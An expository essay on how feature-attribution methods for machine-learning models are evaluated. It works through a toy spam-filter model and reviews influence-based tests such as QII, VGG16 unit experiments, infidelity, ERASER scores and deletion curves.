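# Can feature attributions be validated by their influence on a model's output? The dispute over evaluating interpretability methods

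## What a feature attribution claims and why it is hard to check

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained model takes an input and returns one or more scores. An image classifier returns a score for each class on its list, a credit model returns an estimate of the risk that an applicant will default, and a language model returns a score for every word that could come next. People who rely on a score often want to know what produced it. They can read the formula of a small model, but a modern neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and people learn little from reading them.

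Feature attribution is one response to this. An attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to a given output. A feature can be part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a field in a table, or a unit inside the model, such as a neuron, whose value the network computes from the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a standard formal definition. It uses a model F, an input x = (x1, …, xn) and a second input x′, the baseline, which represents the absence of the features (for photographs, often a black image). An attribution is then a list (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to the prediction F(x), relative to x′. They defend the use of a baseline by arguing that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

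Researchers also have to specify which number in the model's output they are explaining, called the quantity of interest. A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand scores, and the pixels that raise the score for "wolf" may not be the ones that raise it above the score for "dog".

That leaves the word "contribution", which the definition uses and does not explain. Each method of attribution fills it in differently.

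### Four ways to compute an attribution

The simplest candidate is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced gradient maps for image classifiers, in which one backward pass through the network gives a value for every pixel. The gradient takes little compute, but it describes only how the score changes very close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although moving x from its baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

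Leave-one-out changes one feature all the way to its baseline value instead of by a tiny amount. It keeps the other features as they are, runs the model again and measures how far the score falls.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up slopes along the straight line from baseline to input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The function that flattens out has a slope of 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so its average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the function's output.

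Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a model, it switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in score. These credits depend on the order of switching, so the method averages them over all orders. With n features there are n! orders, so for large inputs software estimates the average from a sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this idea.

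### A toy model with two correct attributions

These definitions come apart in a model small enough to work through by hand. Let

s = 4·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3

with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0). One can picture a spam filter in which x1 and x2 record whether the words "prize" and "winner" occur and x3 records a suspicious link. Either word adds 4 points, the other word then adds nothing, and the link adds 2. The message scores 4 + 2 = 6 and the baseline scores 0, so there are 6 points to explain.

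Under leave-one-out, setting x1 to 0 leaves the score at 4·max(0, 1) + 2 = 6, so x1 gets 0. The same holds for x2, because x1 still supplies the 4 points. Setting x3 to 0 lowers the score to 4, so x3 gets 2. The attribution is (0, 0, 2).

For Shapley there are six orders in which to switch the features on:

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
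| x3, x1, x2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each word is added before the other in half of the orders, and it is then credited with all 4 points. The attribution is (2, 2, 2).

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how far the score falls when one feature is removed and the others stay, and by that measure only the link mattered. Shapley divides all 6 points among the features, and here each gets an equal share. A spammer who can delete only one feature should use the leave-one-out values, (0, 0, 2), and delete the link. Those values add up to only 2 of the 6 points, so they don't suit someone who needs to account for the full score.

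Each attribution also discards most of the model. Leave-one-out also gives (0, 0, 2) for s = 2·x3, a model that ignores both words. Shapley also gives (2, 2, 2) for s = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3, in which the words' effects add up and neither word can replace the other. In each case, the attribution alone can't distinguish the model from the toy.

The gradient-based methods do not break the tie, because the max function has a kink at (1, 1, 1) that leaves the slopes for x1 and x2 undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that integrated gradients does not exist for max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), since the kink runs along the whole path. If x2 is lowered to 0.9, every method works again, but the results differ: integrated gradients gives (4, 0, 2), leave-one-out gives (0.4, 0, 2) and Shapley gives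 (2.2, 1.8, 2). Sundararajan and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement for min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), where their own method, integrated gradients, gives x1 all the credit and Shapley divides it evenly. They called preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

### Why labels cannot settle it

So knowing a model's complete formula is not enough to determine a single attribution. The problem is worse for real networks, because nobody has a readable formula to start from.

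Machine learning researchers normally settle disputes between methods with a benchmark, counting how often each method gets the right answer on examples where the answer is known. Attributions have no such known answers. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* starts from this problem, stating that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that simulated data can supply only something resembling it.

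The labels that datasets do have don't show which pixels a classifier used, so they can't settle whether an attribution is correct. Suppose a photograph is labelled "cabbage butterfly" and a person has drawn a box around the insect. One could score an attribution by the share of it that falls inside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this test and rejected it. On a butterfly photograph, their method also highlighted pixels on the leaf, and the leaf may well have raised the classifier's score, since surroundings can help a classifier. An attribution that highlights the leaf is marked down equally whether the method has misfired or the classifier really does rely on leaves, which its engineers would want to know. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that would separate a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of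 altering the data.

Explanations in words have the same problem. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on models that answer questions about images, notes that an explanation can give objectively correct reasons for an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. The paper's worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The explanation gives the judge a false reason to trust the prediction.

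Two of their rules for testing faithfulness follow almost directly. The first is that tests should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second is that tests should not use human-provided labels for the right answer or the right evidence. An explanation method has to work on a model's wrong predictions too, and testing against such labels favours methods that show what the model should have done.

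Jacovi and Goldberg name Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper among the works that blur the two properties, and its user study supports their claim. Lundberg and Lee told participants a story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so the profit was $5. This is the same max function as in the toy model, and the Shapley split is $3, $2 and $0. The way participants divided the credit agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. But the participants knew the full rule, so their answers are evidence about which way of sharing credit people find natural and don't show whether SHAP describes a network whose rule nobody knows.

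Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An attribution compresses a complicated function into a short list of numbers, so it will always misrepresent the function on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected the search for a strictly faithful method to fail. They asked for graded measures that would show when a method is faithful enough to use. The field has not agreed on such a measure. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which covered language models' explanations of their own answers, found no accepted metric and raised the concern that training on human preferences might favour persuasive explanations over faithful ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every proxy for it rests on its own assumptions.

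### How far the methods disagree in practice

The missing ground truth matters more because the common methods give different results on real models. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Interpretation Quality Score for Measuring the Quality of Interpretability Methods*, ran six of them on a film review that a model had classed as negative: "a substantial arc of change that doesn't produce any real transformation". For the word "arc", two methods gave a strong positive contribution, one gave a strong negative one, two gave weaker contributions with opposite signs, and integrated gradients gave zero. Xie and colleagues proposed ranking the methods by a quality score that includes how well each method's results overlap with words that human annotators had picked out. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that part of the score measures plausibility.

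Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured disagreement between methods more widely, using six methods on four datasets. They compared rankings because 24 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words, and looser measures also showed severe disagreement. For a neural network that predicted criminal-risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On image pixels, integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.001 with SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they had often run into such disagreements.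 In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so different methods make different errors. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that methods disagree mostly because they measure different things. They trained a small network on simulated data in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects of four variables plus noise. One variable, X2, had an average value of 2 and entered the sum directly. The gradient gave X2 a value close to its slope of 1 on every example. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave about 2 on average, which is how much X2 adds to the outcome compared with a value of zero. When the baseline was the average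 value of X2, its attributions centred on zero. All three results accurately describe the same effect.

The results on the criminal-risk data fit this account rather well. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also measures a slope, and that gradient-times-input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, which also splits up the output. Agreement between the two pairs was much weaker. But Koenen and Wright worked with tables of a few variables whose effects they had set themselves, so their simulation doesn't rule out that attribution methods are simply wrong on a large image or language network.

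Even methods that share a name can answer different questions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that different ways of computing Shapley attributions give very different results, depending on what replaces an absent feature. Some versions assign credit to features that the model never reads. Suppose the spam filter's data contained a fourth field that always equalled x3. A version that fills in absent features from their correlations with the present ones would split the link's credit between the two fields, although the formula does not use the fourth. The attributions for the toy model above use the version that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend, which sets absent features to a fixed baseline.

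*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question. This is right for the toy model, but checking is still useful. A user who has settled on a question needs to know whether they can use the numbers to answer it for this particular network, and whether the numbers are useful.

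Researchers have proposed four ways to check whether an attribution is correct. The most widely used tests influence by changing the features that the attribution ranks highly and seeing whether the output changes as the scores imply. The second uses planted mechanisms: researchers build or train a known rule into a model, so they know the correct attribution in advance and can see which methods recover it. The third tests usefulness by giving the attribution to a person or an AI agent and measuring whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour or fix its faults. The fourth combines axioms, which are mathematical conditions that any acceptable attribution must satisfy, with control tests, such as scrambling the model's parameters to see whether the attribution changes.

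## The case for judging attributions by their influence on the output

The argument for influence tests is short enough to set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attribution states what the output depended on.
2. If the output depended on a feature, changing that feature changes the output.
3. A computer can make the change and measure the result, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks right.
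4. Researchers can therefore test an attribution with numbers, by changing features and comparing the effects with the scores.

Anyone who can run a model can change an input and run it again. The test also seems to meet Jacovi and Goldberg's two rules, since it uses neither people's opinions of an explanation nor their labels for the right answer. Researchers dispute all three premises, though, including some who developed the approach.

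### Quantitative Input Influence

Suppose a moving company uses a classifier to hire staff, and the inputs include each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two inputs correlate with each other and with the hiring decisions. Which one the classifier uses matters legally, because the company might defend selecting for strength as a business necessity. Correlations can't show which input the classifier uses, so Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed an experiment on the classifier itself.

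In their illustration, the classifier approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces every woman's gender field with a random value, runs the classifier again and finds that the number of approved women stays the same. Doing this to the lifting field instead produces a 20% increase in women's hiring. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influenced the decisions about women and gender did not. The general formula for Quantitative Input Influence (QII) is

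ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Q is the quantity of interest, here the share of women who get approved. X stands for the applicants as they appear in the data, and X₋ᵢUᵢ stands for the same applicants after the analyst replaces each one's value in field i with a random draw from that field's overall distribution. The draw ignores the applicant's other fields, which breaks the correlation between field i and the rest. The analyst only needs to run the model, not see its parameters.

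*Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) describes the general approach of comparing a model's outcomes on the data with its outcomes after one feature has changed. Permutation importance, an older method, does this by shuffling one column of a table and recording how far the model's accuracy falls.

Datta and colleagues compared QII with measures of association by training classifiers in pairs, one with gender among its inputs and one without. On US census data, where the task was to predict income, the correlation between gender and a logistic regression's predictions was 0.218 with the gender input and 0.215 without it. The QII of gender fell from 0.036 to 0. On survey data about young people's arrests, the correlation fell from 0.265 to 0.253 and the QII from 0.135 to 0. The zeros follow from the definition, since a classifier that never receives gender can't respond to a change in it.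 But the correlation hardly changed, so an auditor could not have used it to identify which classifier used gender.

A classifier can have a QII of zero for gender and still be unfair, because other inputs can stand in for gender. To find such inputs, Datta and colleagues changed the quantity of interest to the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. In one income classifier, marital status had more influence on that gap than sex did.

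They also tested QII on a mechanism they had planted themselves, so the case for it already rested partly on examples with a known answer. They gave people random ZIP codes and automatically rejected members of one group in a chosen fraction of those codes. As they raised the fraction, the measured influence of gender rose almost linearly. In *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017) ran a similar check on a film recommender by simulating users with known tastes. With enough simulated users, the influence scores matched the true tastes better than they matched random tastes.

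### When no single change matters

The second premise fails in its simple form. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that approves only people who are both old and high-earning. A young person with a low income would still be rejected if only their age or only their income changed. Each feature therefore has zero influence, although the classifier uses only these two. The toy spam filter had the same problem with "prize" and "winner".

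In real data, it is common for no single feature to have any influence on the output. Datta and colleagues measured the influence of every feature for 19,537 people in the census data and found this to be true for more than half of them.

Their remedy was to randomise several features together. Suppose half the population is old and half has a high income, independently of each other. If an analyst randomises both features for the young person on a low income, the classifier approves a quarter of the resulting profiles, so the pair has an influence of ¼ on the rejection. To divide this between the two features, the analyst can randomise them one after the other. The first adds 0 and the second adds ¼, so averaging over both orders gives each feature ⅛. This is the Shapley calculation again, with randomised features in place of a fixed baseline.

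A weaker form of the premise is still true. If the output depends on a feature, then some change that includes the feature changes the output. But measuring influence this way requires choosing how much weight to give each combination of features. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each size of combination, while the Banzhaf index, another measure from the study of voting power, gives equal weight to every combination. Datta and colleagues preferred the Shapley value but acknowledged that any such choice "reflects some normative approach".

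### Influence on units inside a network

QII suits tabular data, where people already know what each field means. A single pixel has no such meaning, and Datta and colleagues left image and speech recognition to later work. *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018), a doctoral dissertation, divides the task into finding which factors influenced the outcome and working out what those factors mean. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) did both for image classifiers. They measured the influence of units inside the network and then looked at which parts of an image those units responded to.

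Their measure requires three choices. The first is a slice, which cuts the network in two at some layer: a function h computes the layer's units z from the input x, and a function g computes the rest of the way from z to the output. The user also picks a quantity of interest f, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), and a distribution of interest P, which says which inputs to average over. The influence of unit j is

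χⱼ(f, P) = ∫ ∂g/∂zⱼ · P(x) dx, with the slope taken at z = h(x).

The formula gives the average rate at which the quantity changes when unit j changes slightly, taken over the inputs in the distribution P. If P contains a single input and the slice is the input layer, the result is the plain gradient. If P covers the straight line from a baseline to the input, the result is close to integrated gradients. Leino and colleagues also derived the formula from a set of axioms.

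They illustrated it with VGG16, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. They used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible" as the quantity of interest, to find out how the network distinguishes the two. They measured influence at an intermediate layer of feature maps, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. On photographs that the network had labelled "sports car", the most influential feature map mostly picked out the top of the car. When they explained the "sports car" score alone for one photograph, the two most influential units picked out a wheel and the side of the car. Convertibles also have wheels and sides, so one would expect these units to raise both scores and their influence to largely cancel in the difference.

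The distribution of inputs determines how general the explanation is. Measuring influence on one photograph explains one decision. Averaging influence over all the photographs of a class shows what the network tends to use for that class, and averaging over the full dataset finds the units that matter most overall.

The spam filter shows why a unit can be easier to explain than an input. Suppose the filter first computes z = max(x1, x2), which records whether either word occurs, and then computes the score as 4·z + 2·x3. The slope with respect to z is 4 for every message. The kink that left the slopes for x1 and x2 undefined comes before z, so it doesn't affect this slope.

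The same filter illustrates a dispute over the first premise. When a message contains neither word, z is 0 and adds nothing to the score, but its influence is still 4. Leino and colleagues distinguish influence, which is how sensitive the quantity is to a unit, from attribution in a narrower sense, which is how much of the quantity belongs to that unit. In the narrower sense, z gets 0. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, who favoured this narrower sense, had objected that influence measures give unintuitive results because the scores need not add up to the change in output from the baseline. Leino and colleagues saw no reason why sensitivity scores should add up in this way, and they suspected that both kinds of measure have their uses.

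If they are right, an influence test can reject an attribution that correctly measures what it was designed to measure. Someone who tests the spam filter's Shapley values by deleting one word at a time will see no change for either word, and may wrongly conclude that the values are wrong. The premise holds only for attributions meant to predict the effect of the particular change the tester makes.

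Some researchers also doubt that these measures capture causes in the full sense. Yair Zick, who co-wrote the QII paper, later co-wrote *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Viswanathan and Zick, 2021), which states that no earlier measure had taken a provably causal approach. It starts from Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of a causal explanation. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) still saw a need for a precise definition of the question "why did this outcome occur?". These researchers object to treating influence as a complete account of why an outcome occurred, but their objections don't cast doubt on the measured effect of a specified change.

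### The 2018 experiments on VGG16

Leino and colleagues first tested their scores by removal. They ranked the units in VGG16's first fully connected layer by influence, set them to zero one after another, starting with the most influential, and recorded how fast the predicted class's score fell. For comparison, they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients. They averaged the results over five randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

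The score fell faster when Leino and colleagues removed internal units than when they removed pixels. It made little difference whether they ranked the units separately for each photograph or used one average ranking for the whole class. For pixels, the class-wide ranking did much worse than the individual ones. They took this as evidence that the influential units stand for concepts that recur across a class.

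The second finding is more informative than the first, because the comparison of speed changes both the method and the layer. A unit late in the network already combines information from much of the image, so removing 1% of such units differs from removing 1% of the pixels. The test also goes beyond the definition of influence, which is an average slope and need not predict what happens when a unit is set to zero. The steep fall is therefore a real finding about this network, even if critics object that influence methods are being judged by their own standard.

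The second experiment kept the influential units and removed the rest. For a given class, Leino and colleagues kept the units with the largest positive influence and those with the largest negative influence, set all the others in the layer to zero, and used what remained as a classifier that decides only whether an image belongs to the class. They called this an expert. They built rival experts by keeping the units with the highest average activation, meaning the units that took the largest values on images of the class. Recall is the share of a class's images that a classifier recognises:

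| Class | Full model | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, so the experts did not gain recall by labelling other things as chainsaws. The best influence-based experts used less than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 units, and some matched the full model with as few as 1%. Activation-based experts needed at least half of the units to match it. In every case Leino and colleagues tried, activation-based experts that kept only about 1% of the units recognised no images of the class.

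Leino and colleagues tried many values for the number of units to keep and chose those with the best recall. This method overstates recall unless one then measures it on new images. The activation-based experts also beat the full model on all five classes, so some of the gain probably comes from pruning and tuning in general. The gap between the influence-based and activation-based experts is a fairer measure of what influence adds, and it ranges from .08 for park benches to .50 for chainsaws.

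It's also unclear how well an expert explains the full model. The full network misses 86% of chainsaws and the expert misses 29%, so the expert does not reproduce the network's behaviour. It shows that the expert's units carry enough information to recognise a chainsaw, while other units in the full network evidently push the decision away from the correct answer. A faithful explanation would also have to account for the network's failures. The experts that match the full model's recall with 1% of the units come closer, but two classifiers with equal recall can recognise different images.

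The comparison with activation is more convincing, and it supports the paper's main point that a unit can be highly active without contributing to the output. A unit's effect on a score depends on how later layers use it. If a unit has the value 10 and the next layer multiplies it by 0, it adds nothing, but a unit with the value 1 and a weight of 5 adds 5. Someone who selects units only by how strongly they respond to chainsaws will pick the first unit.

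Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar gap in language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, they report that the internal features that best capture patterns in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes recent methods that still select features by comparing their activations on contrasting inputs.

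### Intervention as a goal of interpretability

The argument so far treats a change in the output as evidence that an explanation is correct. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue that intervention is also "a fundamental goal of interpretability", because people often want to understand a language model in order to control it, for instance to remove a bias. If a method identifies a feature as representing references to Paris, then raising that feature should produce more of them. If it does, this shows that the explanation was right about the feature and also gives the user the control they wanted.

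They tested this on four language models with ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga. For each topic, they raised the matching internal feature while the model continued one of 210 prompts. A program then checked whether the topic word appeared in the text, so that part of the result needed no human judgment.

Other parts of the experiment did need judgement, which bears on the third premise. Strong interventions made the models repeat themselves, so Bhalla and colleagues also had a language model score the text for coherence. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model had produced the text. They also had to write suitable prompts, since a feature for unicorns can't sensibly affect the answer to a calculus problem. Likewise, a computer could produce the VGG16 removal curves unaided, but someone had to look at the highlighted region to say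 that a feature map responded to the top of a car.

A feature's label can be wrong even when the feature has a strong effect. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes encoded beans in general, so raising it only sometimes produced the word "coffee". A low score in their test can mean that the feature has little effect or that its label is wrong.

Once Bhalla and colleagues took coherence into account, every internal method did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic. They call this a critical shortcoming of current methods for applications that need control. It is also a problem for ranking explanations by control alone, because a prompt would rank first even though it gives the user no information about how the model works inside.

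## How influence is turned into a score

In an influence test, the evaluator measures the effects of changes, compares them with the attribution and reduces the comparison to a number. Researchers have invented many ways to do the last two steps. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups and found no standard protocol for choosing among them.

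The best-known influence scores test three different claims. Some test whether the attribution's numbers predict how far the output moves. Others test whether removing the highly ranked features lowers the output, and a third group tests whether those features alone are enough to keep it high. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight of these scores this way.

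The toy spam filter, s = 4·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3, is small enough that all of these can be computed by hand. The message (1, 1, 1) has three features, so there are seven ways to remove one or more of them. The last two columns of the table show the drop that each attribution predicts, which is the sum of its values for the removed features.

| Features set to 0 | Score left | Actual drop | Leave-one-out (0, 0, 2) predicts | Shapley (2, 2, 2) predicts |
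|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x1, x3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x2, x3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

### Predicting the size of the change

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is the average squared error of these predictions:

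INFD(φ) = E[ (I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Here φ is the attribution and I is the change that the evaluator subtracts from the input, drawn at random from a distribution the evaluator chooses. The product I·φ is each feature's change times its attribution, summed over all features. A lower score is better, and 0 means that every prediction was exact.

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, leave-one-out predicts all three drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Shapley is off by 2 for each word and exact for the link, so its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0)/3 = 8/3. If the evaluator instead uses all seven removals with equal weight, the ranking reverses. Leave-one-out is off by 4 in the two removals that include both words, so its infidelity is (16 + 16)/7 = 32/7. Shapley is off by 2 in four removals, so its infidelity is 16/7.

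Yeh and colleagues proved that this dependence on the choice of removals is general. For any suitable distribution of changes, one can calculate the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. If they remove one whole feature at a time, it is leave-one-out. Shapley values are the best attribution when a set of k out of d features has a weight proportional to

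(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. The formula divides by zero when k = d, and the usual remedy is to require that the attributions add up exactly to the drop from removing everything. In the toy model, the other six removals all get the same weight, and on those six the two attributions tie at 8/3. Only the requirement about the total separates them, and only Shapley meets it.

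When all seven removals have equal weight, the best possible attribution is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) rather than either of these two. Its infidelity is 10/7, although its values add up to only 4.5 of the 6 points. The evaluator's choice of a distribution of changes therefore determines which attribution scores best, and a developer who knows the distribution can compute that attribution directly. Yeh and colleagues regard this as an advantage and use it to design new explanation methods.

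Infidelity also requires attributions in the right units. Suppose a model adds 0.3 points for each unit of a feature whose value is 10 and whose baseline is 0. The formula multiplies the attribution by the change of 10, so the attribution should be the slope, 0.3. A method that reports the feature's whole contribution, 3, would appear to predict a drop of 30. Yeh and colleagues therefore advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. In the toy model every feature changes by 1, so the two kinds are equal.

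Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, make a weaker demand: the predicted drops only have to rise and fall with the actual ones. Their score, which later work calls faithfulness correlation, is

corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, s(x) − s(x with S at baseline) ),

taken over sets S of one fixed size. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For large inputs, Bhatt and colleagues sample the sets at random and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate.

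For sets of one feature in the toy model, leave-one-out has a correlation of 1, the best possible score. For sets of two, it predicts drops of 0, 2 and 2, but the actual drops are 4, 2 and 2, so the correlation is −1, the worst possible score. The Shapley values predict the same drop for every set of a given size, so their correlation is undefined at both sizes. A reported correlation therefore means little without the set size, although three features make for an extreme case and few real attributions are as uniform as these Shapley values.

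Dembinsky and colleagues at DFKI, a German research centre, group infidelity and faithfulness correlation into one family with several similar scores. Infidelity depends on the scale of the attributions, while correlation does not. An attribution of (0, 0, 20) still has a correlation of 1 on single removals, but it predicts a drop of 20 points for a link that is worth 2, and its infidelity is 108. Correlation is therefore suitable for someone who only needs to know which features matter more than others, but not for someone who will read the attributions as points.

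### Removing the named features or keeping only them

Many explanations name a few features and give no numbers, and people often use an attribution in this way too, by reading off the top few. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores for such a selection, which they call a rationale. If R is the set of selected words, then

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

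sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

where s is the model's probability for the class it predicted. A high comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the selected words. Sufficiency runs the other way: a low value means that the words support the prediction without any help from the rest of the text.

In the toy model, the two scores disagree about whether {x1} or {x3} is the better explanation. Comprehensiveness is 0 for {x1} and 2 for {x3}, so {x3} is better by that score. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, is 6 − 4 = 2 for {x1} and 6 − 2 = 4 for {x3}, so {x1} is better. The scores still disagree when the explanation can include two features. Comprehensiveness is highest for {x1, x2}, at 4, but sufficiency is best for {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, at 0, because one word and the link reproduce the full 6 points.

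The definitions help explain these reversals. Keeping only the selected words, R, is the same as removing all the others, so the sufficiency of R is the comprehensiveness of the words it leaves out. When two features can replace each other, leaving one out of the selection doesn't affect sufficiency but greatly changes comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

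To apply these scores to an attribution, someone has to decide how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues' first rule was to take as many as human annotators had marked on average in that dataset. This brings human labels back into a test that was supposed to do without them, though only to set a number. They also proposed averaging over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and used this version to compare three methods:

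| Movie reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | .187 | .093 |
| Gradient | .142 | .112 |
| Attention weights | .129 | .097 |
| Random scores | .058 | .330 |

LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. It had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets and the best sufficiency on six, so the same method usually ranked first on both scores. This is some evidence that the toy model overstates the conflict between them. But LIME had an advantage, because both scores also measure how the output changes when the text is altered.

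Both scores depend on the model as well as the explanation, so the random scores are needed as a baseline for interpreting the others. On a dataset of sentence pairs, random selections had a better (lower) sufficiency than attention weights, .487 compared with .583. On the movie reviews, attention weights agreed best with the words that people had marked but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, so a plausible explanation can evidently do poorly on an influence test.

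### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues proposed the removal test that Leino and colleagues later ran on VGG16 in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). Samek's group wanted an objective measure of the quality of heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over images. They compared three ways of producing heatmaps on three large collections of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which co-author Sebastian Bach had helped to develop, performed best.

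The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) condenses such a test into one number. DeYoung and colleagues write it as

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σ (s(x) − s(x without Rₖ)), for k = 0 to K,

where Rₖ contains the features removed by step k. It is the comprehensiveness score averaged along the ranking, and higher is better. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measure the area under the curve of the remaining probability instead, so that lower is better, and call this the deletion score. They pair it with an insertion score, for which the evaluator starts from an uninformative image and adds pixels in order of importance. A high area under that curve means that the first pixels were enough to bring the class probability up.

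Only the order of the features matters for these curves. In the toy model:

| Order | Drops as features go | Mean drop | Scores as features return | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | 2, 2, 6 | 10/3 | 2, 6, 6 | 14/3 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0, 4, 6 | 10/3 | 4, 4, 6 | 14/3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0, 2, 6 | 8/3 | 4, 6, 6 | 16/3 |

(These means leave out step 0, at which nothing has changed. Counting it, as DeYoung and colleagues do, turns 10/3 into 10/4 and leaves the ranking as it was.)

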